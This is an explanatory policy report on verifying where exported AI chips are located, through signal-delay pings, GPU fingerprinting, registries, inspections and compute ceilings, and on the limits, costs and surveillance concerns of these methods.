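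Nvidia has also developed fleet-monitoring software that uses signal delay. In *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, an Nvidia official says the software's location information is comparable to what other internet-based services provide. This claim is modest and much less specific than a figure of 50 miles.

### What can go wrong

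A copied private key undermines the conclusion most, because the timing may be accurate but refer to a different machine. The record would place the chip in Johor when the measurement showed only that a holder of its key was near Johor. The delay would look normal, and adding landmarks would not help.

How likely this is depends on the hardware. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits directly on the chip and is very difficult to remove. But Nvidia did not design Confidential Compute to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a smuggler has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on current chips.

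A compromised landmark can report false times, which makes any conclusion that depends on it unreliable. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* is designed to remain accurate when some landmarks report false times, but it needs enough landmarks that report true ones. Placing landmarks inside a restricted country would improve the measurements there, but that country's government could then tamper with them more easily.

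Adding delay to the network path enlarges the area where the chip might be, so the operator can no longer show that it is somewhere permitted. Added delay can also distort estimates of the chip's most likely position. IAPS cites experiments that moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. An unusually fast path is a bigger problem for a smuggling check, because it can make a chip seem closer than it is. Distance limits based on calibration or fibre speed may then be wrong, but the limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum still holds.

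The implementation outline states that proxies and artificial delays cannot defeat the system, and that faster paths would take significant resources and risk detection. IAPS thinks that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the results. The outline's claim is justified when the operator only checks whether a chip is close enough to a landmark to be outside China, because added delay cannot help a smuggler pass that test. It is less justified for a system that tries to pinpoint chips anywhere in the world.

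A chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald stress that delay measurement works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. If smugglers divert a chip before that, the operator never gets a first reading. If a chip stops replying later, the operator knows only where it was when it last replied.

Chips often stop responding for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 450 a year without any smuggling. Under the implementation outline, owners would have to report resales and decommissioning so that the operator can separate these cases from suspicious ones.

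Despite these weaknesses, IAPS considers the method worth deploying, and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. It expects imperfect checks to deter companies anxious to avoid being caught. It thinks they would probably also deter better-funded companies that want to cheat in secret, since those companies would have to constantly maintain a consistent false location. A state that does not mind being discovered could probably get around the checks, though at some cost.

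### Recognising a chip without its key

One response to the risk of stolen keys is to identify chips by their physical peculiarities. Two chips of the same model are never perfectly identical, because manufacturing leaves small differences between them. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested whether a program could use these differences to tell GPUs apart. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes.)

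Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between GPUs, and the record of that order serves as the fingerprint. A starting number called the seed determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. A manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling a chip. A landmark could later send one of those seeds as a challenge and compare the result with the record.

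Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. From each set of ten runs, they used eight as the record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.3% to 99.5%. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval from 98.5% to 100%.

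These are strong results for a small trial, but picking one GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel say the method still needs to be tested on more chips, at different temperatures, and after transport or a restart. They also have not shown that an adversary without the chip would be unable to imitate its fingerprint.

Timing may be the hardest obstacle. Each run of the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark would have to subtract as processing time. If the running time varied by just 1%, or 29 ms, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km at fibre speed, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time could hide a chip's move, but they report no figures for how much it varied. In its current form, the fingerprint is more convincing as a check on a chip's identity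 than as part of a distance measurement.

### Cost and who should run the system

The published cost estimates are low but differ widely. In 2024, IAPS estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and described these unit costs as extremely tentative. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Their landmark range matches the figures in Transformer, which are based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

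The gap comes from both the number of servers and the price of each one. Denser coverage improves accuracy, so an operator that wanted 50-mile precision would probably pay near the upper end. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 400 restricted chips, based on the average in C4ADS's records of Chinese purchases. However, the estimates cover only software and servers, not the staff who would follow up suspicious readings or the work that chip owners would have to do on their own networks.

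CSET's September 2026 assessment compared location verification methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It found that a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach. CSET rates pings above video inspections, inventory software and requests to mail in a chip. It expects pings to be cheaper than physical inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows, and it calls their cost feasible but non-trivial.

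CSET's recommendations address some practical weaknesses that a focus on signal speed can obscure. For example, a chip may change hands several times, until no one company is clearly responsible for knowing where it should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body record each chip's intended location and report any mismatch. It also recommends that BIS let companies try different methods and choose which to require only after a testing period.

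Proposals differ on who should operate the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip makers, with BIS periodically asking exporters or chip users to start the pings. CSET recommends an independent third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker would be checking its own customers, and might lose sales if it reported them. Nvidia's software follows the model CSET advises against, since it times replies to Nvidia's own servers.

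## Keeping a chip registry and checking it on site

A delay measurement can show that a chip is in southern Malaysia. To decide whether it should be there, an inspector also needs to know which chip it is, who owns it and where its export authorisation allows it to be. A chip registry holds these details, usually with one entry per serial number.

IAPS distinguishes between verifying that a chip is at its registered location and verifying only that it is not in a restricted country. The second check needs the registry to list which chips should reply, but not their addresses, since a reply from Shenzhen is suspicious whoever owns the chip. Without that list, nobody would notice if a server were diverted before installation and its eight chips never replied.

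BIS already has part of such a record, because licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these documents show cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep such logs and report twice a year. Elsewhere, an inspector may arrive without knowing how many chips to expect. The visit could still be useful if a very large order had supposedly gone to a building too small to hold it.

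### What the registries would contain

The main proposals go back to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a CNAS working paper by Fist and Grunewald. They wrote that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips should be, which they considered a primary problem for enforcement. They proposed a central registry of chip ownership, with a duty to report when an owner resells, destroys or loses a chip. Exporters would supply the data under a licence that BIS would normally approve, much as they already report on shipments of some high-performance computers.

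Later proposals differ in what they would record and who would be in charge.

| Proposal | What each entry would hold | Who would keep it | What happens on resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Chip's identifier and owner | BIS | Someone must report the sale |
| U.S. Congress, May 2025 bill | Location and current end-user | Commerce Department, if it chooses | No set procedure, but licence holders may have to supply information |
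| U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026 amendment | Location and current end-user | Commerce Department, if it chooses | No set procedure, but sellers and distributors may also have to supply information |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Serial number and owner | BIS | Registry ideally covers re-exports, if foreign governments cooperate |
| CSET, 2026 | Chip's intended location | BIS, chip designers or trusted third parties | The same body stays responsible for the chip |

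None of these registries would have a field for the chip's workload. The closest field is "current end-user" in the two versions of the Chip Security Act, and the 2025 text does not define it. If the term means the company that runs the server, the entry for the rented server in the earlier example would name the Malaysian data-centre company and omit the missile institute's front company. If it includes anyone who rents the server, somebody would have to update the entry for every new customer, perhaps every week.

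A registry also depends on what sellers and owners declare. Avellar and Grunewald describe testing those declarations by having an auditor pick a random sample of chips and compare each licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Smugglers can forge documents, so the test would mainly catch careless companies.

### Why CSET wants one body in charge

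CSET's Jacob Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, that a chip may go from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, there are only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but they supply a large and scattered network of small resellers.

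Legal responsibility weakens as a chip is resold. Once a distributor or reseller has sold a chip on, Nvidia and the server maker are not liable for what happens to it unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert it. BIS guidance requires exporters to ask questions when an order looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid the answers. This duty applies to the exporter's own sale and does not require tracking the chip through later ones.

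To reduce non-compliance, CSET wants a single body to stay responsible for tracking each chip. If the duty passed to each new owner instead, the company responsible for reporting a missing chip might be the one that had smuggled it.

The central body would still have to learn about each resale, and a smuggler has no reason to report one. But if a resale went unreported, the seller's name would stay in the registry, and the seller would have to account for the chip. Under the CNAS proposal, BIS could respond to a missing chip by investigating the registered owner and any previous owners, and could issue a temporary denial order to stop the owner from buying more controlled chips. Honest sellers would therefore have good reason to report resales promptly. The threat would have little effect on a shell company that had already dissolved, although investigators could still use its registry entry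 to find out who had supplied it.

### Inspecting a data centre

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first submits its export licence, end-use statement, shipping logs, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They take photographs with the time and place embedded, then file a report listing any discrepancies.

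BIS could do the on-site checks itself, but according to CNAS it made only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, around a tenth of them before granting a licence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

The timing of a visit matters as much as the procedure. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable mechanism, but Rehman objects that periodic does not mean random. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment off the site or bring borrowed equipment in. Asking for documents shortly before a visit also warns the owner. BIS could avoid this by requiring every site to keep its inventory and rack map on file at all times.

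### The Super Micro indictment

The March 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro shows how an inventory check can fail. The account below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. These are allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. Super Micro said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation (Fortune, 2026).

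Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, with false documents naming it as the end user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

When the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working physical replicas. Some of these dummies stood in a rented warehouse during the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly reused some of them for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker preparing the dummies by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an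 assistant from a local law firm during the Commerce inspection. The Justice Department does not say whether the dummies fooled either set of inspectors.

An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have found the right number of servers, with the right serial numbers, at the right address. A registry alone would not have exposed the scheme, because its entries would probably have come from the same false documents.

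Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet against the names submitted beforehand, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. A stronger approach is to use serial numbers only as a first screen, then switch on a sample of chips and have each one produce cryptographic proof of its identity, which a replica could not do. This test takes longer, and inspectors may struggle to run it in a warehouse without enough power or cooling for AI servers.

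Neither dummies nor real servers still in their boxes could reply to pings, so a missing reply would not distinguish the two. A registry could make a missing reply more informative by recording when the buyer expected to install each server. If hundreds of servers were months overdue, inspectors would have a reason to open the boxes.

### Inspecting by video

With video, inspectors don't have to travel to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In the first, the data centre has fixed cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to watch nuclear material. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions.

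The main new danger is a synthetic video feed, since AI can now generate convincing footage in real time. With fixed cameras, the auditor would control the encrypted stream, and each camera would have a cryptographic certificate to prove which device recorded the footage. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. During a walkthrough, the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as for the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

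These precautions help show that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but not that the servers in it are real. An auditor watching the alleged Super Micro warehouse by video could have seen the same boxes and stickers as an inspector in the room, but would have been less likely to notice a loose label.

Inspecting declared sites also leaves out undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Even a perfect inspection of a registered data centre in Johor would reveal nothing about an unregistered one 20 km away, unless chips were missing from the registered one.

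### Asking for a chip back

With random return requests, BIS would have owners send in chips instead of sending inspectors to them. It would choose serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owners to send in those chips, typically within 24 to 48 hours. An owner would take the chip to a courier such as DHL or FedEx, which would deliver it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check its identifier and look for tampering. In the CNAS version, they would also use the package receipt to check where the chip was sent from. They would then return the chip, ideally within a day or two, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime.

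The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. CNAS assumes that bringing a chip in from China or Russia in that time would be either too difficult or easy to detect. That may be optimistic for some routes. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a good courier might return a single chip in time. Repeatedly returning chips that BIS chose at random would be much harder.

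Researchers disagree about how much return requests can prove. Avellar and Grunewald give them the same high rating as on-site inspections, though they warn that an owner might send a replica or put the requested serial number on a different chip. In Tavenner's interview, CSET's Feldgoise says that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. That objection is persuasive if the receiving office only reads a label, but less so if staff connect the chip to a machine and verify its cryptographic identity. However, CNAS's budget provides for only a camera and a simple scanner.

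Most of the cost of on-site checks would be fixed. CNAS estimated in 2023 that each check would cost about $200 for shipping, replacement and handling, while staff, equipment and spare chips would cost about $10.8 million a year. The total comes to nearly $22,000 per check at 500 checks a year, and about $2,400 at 5,000. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

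To reduce the burden on owners, CNAS suggests that BIS could exempt small purchases, for example of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. This is sensible for a programme aimed at large smuggling operations, but it would also exempt a company that bought just one eight-H100 server.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip at a large site would take too long, so inspectors have to rely on a sample. CNAS gives a formula for the sample size:

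*checks needed = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − missing chips / all chips)*

Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips but 200 of them, or 2%, are missing. Each random check has a 98% chance of picking a chip that is present. The chance that 150 checks all pick chips that are present is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 95%.

If only eight chips are missing, the formula gives about 3,740 checks for the same confidence. This is somewhat high because the formula allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice, which matters in a sample of thousands but hardly at all in a sample of 150. An inspector who never repeats a chip needs about 3,120.

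| Chips missing from 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | About 150 |
| 8 | About 3,120 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

An inspector who planned for 200 missing chips and made 150 checks would have only an 11% chance of detecting the loss of eight.

Sampling is a particularly inefficient way to look for one missing server. If the site keeps its chips in servers of eight, it has 1,250 servers, and a random sample of 3,120 chips would be spread across roughly 1,190 of them, so the inspectors would have to open almost every server. They would do better to count all the servers and then test a smaller sample for authenticity.

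The calculation also assumes that every check gives the right answer. Suppose smugglers replaced the 200 missing chips with dummies, and an inspector recognised a dummy only half the time. The inspector would need about 300 checks instead of 150. If the inspector only read stickers and the dummies had convincing ones, even checking every chip would not reveal the swap.

CNAS designed its programme to detect losses on a much larger scale. It assumed there were one million exported controlled chips worldwide and wanted 90% confidence of detecting the loss if smugglers had taken 10,000. That requires 229 checks, or about 460 a year to cover any six-month period. Finding at least one of eight missing chips in the same stock, with the same confidence, would take about 250,000 checks. Even the expanded programme, at 30,000 checks a year, would need more than eight years to do that many. BIS could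 improve the odds by concentrating on risky buyers, as CNAS recommends, provided it could identify them.

In the last row of the table, the chips never leave the site. If a missile institute rents eight of the 10,000 chips over a network, all 10,000 are still present, genuine and correctly registered, so an inspector could check every one without finding a discrepancy.

### Registries for an international agreement

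Some researchers have proposed registries for a different purpose, to verify that countries are keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. Rehman argues for a compulsory record partly because it could help to verify a future treaty, but such a treaty would probably need a different kind of registry.

The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that greatly surpasses humans. Their draft would require each country to register every cluster with more computing capacity or total memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or have fast enough connections between them.

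Under this definition, two servers with eight H100s each would fall just within the limit, while three in the same building would exceed it. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed it, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100.

Each country would have 120 days to submit its first register to an international technical body and would have to update it at least every 90 days. The register would include the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, along with serial numbers where available. A country would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide a diverted chip by reporting it as scrap. The export registries have no comparable rule, although CNAS would require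 a report when an owner destroyed a chip.

Scher and colleagues combine registration with monitoring of use. Clusters above the limit would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the country would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The export registries don't include monitoring of use, and a chip is accounted for in them once its owner and location are known.

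But the draft agreement exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP, including fine-tuning, from approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach that limit in about a week, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, a week's fine-tuning on a server with eight H100s would use about half of it. A commercial data centre containing the server would probably have to register, but the customer would not have to submit the run for approval.

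The exemption makes sense because the draft aims to prevent superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues judge that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless in that respect. A government worried about missile guidance might set a lower limit. The draft allows the limit to be lowered, perhaps to eight H100s, but Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to become harder as it falls. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

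## Judging what a location record says about workloads

An inspector who has timed a chip's replies and looked the chip up in a registry has a record of which chip replied, when, roughly where it was, who owns it and where its export authorisation allows it to be. Even if every entry is correct, the record is evidence about the chip's work only if prohibited work would have changed at least one entry.

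### Comparing two weeks on one server

In the Johor example, a hospital might rent the server's eight H100s one week to fine-tune an image model on tumour scans. The next week, the missile institute's front company might rent them to fine-tune the same model on satellite photographs.

| Field in the record | Would it differ between the two weeks? |
|---|---|
| Chip's identity | No. The same private keys sign the replies. |
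| Time of each check | No, if the landmark server sets the schedule. |
| Region | No. The server has not moved. |
| Owner | No. The data-centre company owns the server in both weeks. |
| Authorised site | No. The licence names the same address. |

Some designs could leave a trace of activity in the time field. The strictest option in the Chip Security Act would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, so the record would show restarts. If the provider restarted the server between customers, an inspector might be able to tell that one rental had ended and another had begun, but the restart would happen with every customer. A busy server might also reply slightly later than an idle one. The landmark keeps only the shortest of about 20 measurements, which should remove most of that difference, and the server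 would be busy in both weeks.

The owner field could be more useful if the missile institute bought a server instead of renting one. The registry would then list the front company as the owner, and an inspector might notice that the company was six months old and had no other business. But that evidence would come from company records, and timing the server's replies would add nothing to it.

Critics of the Act have made a similar point. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) observes that a server in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives almost the same example. Hoefer concludes that Congress should concentrate on who acquires chips and how they use them. The example correctly shows that a location check cannot identify which of these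 customers is using the server, but "mirage" goes too far because the check can still distinguish a server in Singapore from one in Shenzhen.

### Odds before and after a check

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that a chip's work is prohibited and that it is lawful:

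*likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if prohibited / probability of the evidence if lawful*

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

A ratio above 1 raises the estimated odds of prohibited work, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however accurate the measurement is.

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 servers in Johor. Unknown to the inspector, smugglers have taken eight to China for military use, and front companies are renting two in Johor for conversion runs. The other 990 are in Johor and used for lawful work. Assume that a server in Johor passes a given check 98% of the time and that a smuggled one passes 1% of the time, for example because someone has copied its key. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

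| Situation | Servers before the check | Servers expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| In Johor, lawful work | 990 | 970 |
| In Johor, conversion run | 2 | 2 |
| Smuggled to China | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

For smuggling, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.01 / 0.98, or about 1 in 100, so a server that passes is very unlikely to be in China. For a conversion run in Johor, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.98, or 1, so a pass is not evidence either way. Two in 1,000 servers were doing prohibited work in Johor before the check, and two in about 972 of those that passed are doing it.

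An inspector worried about any kind of prohibited work would still have learned something, since the total has fallen from ten servers to about two. All of that reduction comes from ruling out smuggling. Repeating the check every day for a year would not lower the remaining two, because each check multiplies that number by 1.

The ratio may not be exactly 1. For instance, front companies might prefer careless providers, whose connections might be worse. If the servers that front companies rented passed only 95% of checks, a missed check would be 2.5 times as likely for a conversion run as for lawful work (5% against 2%). That would raise the odds that a missed check came from a conversion run from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 200. An inspector who visited every server that missed a check would still find lawful work almost every time.

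### A ceiling on computation

The record is much more useful for very large jobs, because the number of chips at a site limits how much computation the site can do. That limit is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, utilisation and the time available.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in proposals to regulate the largest models, would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At that utilisation, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

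| H100s at the site | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | About 990 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | About 290 days |
| 32,000 | 10^26 | About 90 days |

An inspector can therefore rule out a site with only 1,000 H100s as the sole location of a 90-day run of that size. The likelihood ratio, as used in the previous section, is effectively zero.

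The 40% utilisation figure is typical, but a skilled team may exceed it. A cautious inspector could assume perfect utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100. The run would then need only about 6,400 chips. No real project achieves perfect utilisation, so the inspector can safely rule out a site with fewer chips than that.

The calculation also requires a complete count. A US registry of exported chips would omit Huawei accelerators in the same hall and smuggled Nvidia chips that nobody had registered there.

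Several sites might also share one job. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that small and medium-sized groups of chips (for example, 5,000 each) could carry out a large training run together. Seven such sites would have 35,000 chips, enough for the 90-day run at 40% utilisation. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data over slower connections, but a government hiding a forbidden run might accept that. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

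Under a proposal called "compute accounting", a data centre records what its chips do, lets a verifier check the entries, and tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A location record helps by showing how many chips the centre has to account for. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has only 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it could not have hosted the whole run in that time, even if it explained none of those hours. But renting eight H100s for a week uses 1,344 chip-hours. To rule out a prohibited job of that size, the site would have to explain more than 99.99% of its hours.

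The threshold of 10^26 FLOP has also become less useful for identifying the most capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

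backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

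At 10^25 FLOP, the 90-day run needs about 3,200 H100s instead of 32,000. An inspector could still rule out a site with a few hundred chips, but many more sites would be large enough to need a closer look. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so the number of chips needed for a given capability may keep falling.

At 40% utilisation, the rented server could perform at most about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. The inspector can rule out jobs that need much more than that, but not smaller ones. The inspector also cannot tell whether the server came close to this limit, because the location record would look the same if the chips had been idle all week.

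### Clusters, moves and missed replies

Some patterns in location data may justify a closer look. IAPS suggests that regulators could search for large clusters of active chips, which might indicate that someone is training a model, and could roughly estimate the model's size. As an example, it cites a US executive order from October 2023, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

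A cluster of that size would be hard to overlook, but it could equally be answering questions for millions of users. Delay measurement also cannot show that the chips are working together. At an accuracy of 50 miles, three unrelated data centres around one city look like a single group. The registry's addresses would separate the three sites but would not show which chips had fast connections to each other.

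Movement is another possible sign. IAPS says that if a chip's usual reply time rises from 2 ms to 5 ms, someone may have moved it, perhaps covertly. It adds that the data centre may instead have changed its connection, or internet traffic may have taken a new route. Comparing the chip with its neighbours should help to distinguish these cases, because a new route would probably slow every server in the building, while moving one server would change only that server's delay.

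Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, described a more direct version of this comparison to Semiconductor Engineering. Neighbouring systems ping one another to detect when one has left the group. This shows that the machines are still together, but not where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The method would not distinguish between customers who rented the same machines.

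A chip that repeatedly fails to reply is more worrying, though the cause is usually innocent. At the fault rate from the US supercomputing centre, a fleet of 100,000 chips loses about 450 a year. If smugglers took another 100, only 18% of the 550 silent chips would be stolen. If owners reported 90% of the faults, just 45 faulty chips would remain unexplained, and 69% of the unexplained silent chips would be stolen. A missing reply is therefore much better evidence of smuggling when the registry is up to date, provided that smugglers do not file false fault reports.

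Very slow replies are also ambiguous. AI Frontiers points out that deliberately delaying a chip's replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps covering the whole globe. A poor network route would have the same effect, as the ping times between Seoul and Shanghai show.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests measuring delays first, then inspecting by video or on site when an anomaly appears. This is a sensible use of weak evidence about diversion, but it would probably not lead an inspector to the missile institute's rented server, which has not moved and still replies to pings. Someone hiding a conversion run would have no reason to interfere with the pings, because they reveal nothing about the run and missed replies would attract attention.

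### Fears of surveillance and backdoors

Chip makers and some of their customers worry instead that location checks would reveal too much or give outsiders control over the chips. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Transformer reports that the proposed tracking legislation appeared to have added to their concerns.

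Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and argued that both were bad ideas. Its slogan, which the CAIS Action Fund quotes, was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to Transformer, Nvidia sees fears about backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

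Distrust could also weaken the policy, because some foreign governments might buy from Huawei if they saw American chips as surveillance equipment, and the United States would learn nothing about those chips. Transformer notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress who supports verification, expects the opposite effect on trade. He told Semiconductor Engineering that verification would let the United States ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts.

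The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more concerned that attackers might exploit a flaw in the location mechanism to learn where chips are in sensitive government, military and infrastructure systems. It compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The government repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

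The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip was hardware designed to let the government read private communications, whereas ping software would reveal only a chip's approximate region. The software would run openly under the owner's control, using existing channels for managing chips. Burga thinks location verification adds no real new opportunity for attack, but geofencing could, because an attacker might gain control of a system that can shut down chips remotely.

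These replies answer the charge that a ping is spyware, because a signed response to a random number contains no training data, model weights or customer files. The replies are less conclusive about security, because a harmless program can still have a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Neither the CAIS Action Fund nor Burga cites an independent security test of the software. Audits would avoid this risk at the most sensitive sites if regulators accepted them in place of the software.

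Fear of a kill switch also has some basis in the proposals. IAPS stresses that location verification would not permit invasive monitoring and would only let owners prove claims about where their chips are. But its report lists "region locking", which disables a chip or limits its capabilities when nobody can verify its location, as something regulators could add. The CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, although the text neither requires nor forbids them. A foreign buyer could reasonably accept that today's location pings are harmless and still worry that a later software update could disable the chip.

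The location data could be sensitive even if the software were secure. A single ping is too coarse to identify a building, but a registry would list addresses and owners. Anyone who stole the whole registry could add up the chips in a country and use the capacity formula to estimate the largest training run those chips could support. They would still not know what any particular customer was running.

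### What the software reports besides location

A bare ping doesn't let anyone see a customer's work, but commercial software may report more. Attestation can also reveal more than a device's identity. According to IAPS, a device can use it to prove what software it is running.

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described Nvidia's location verification system as an optional update for customers, based on the chips' confidential computing features. Nvidia made its software compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the announcement came as chief executive Jensen Huang prepared to answer questions from Congress about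 export controls.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes reports that it combines signal delay with server telemetry, which is data on how the machines are operating, to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations. Newsroom America says Nvidia also offers it to customers for monitoring chip performance across data centres.

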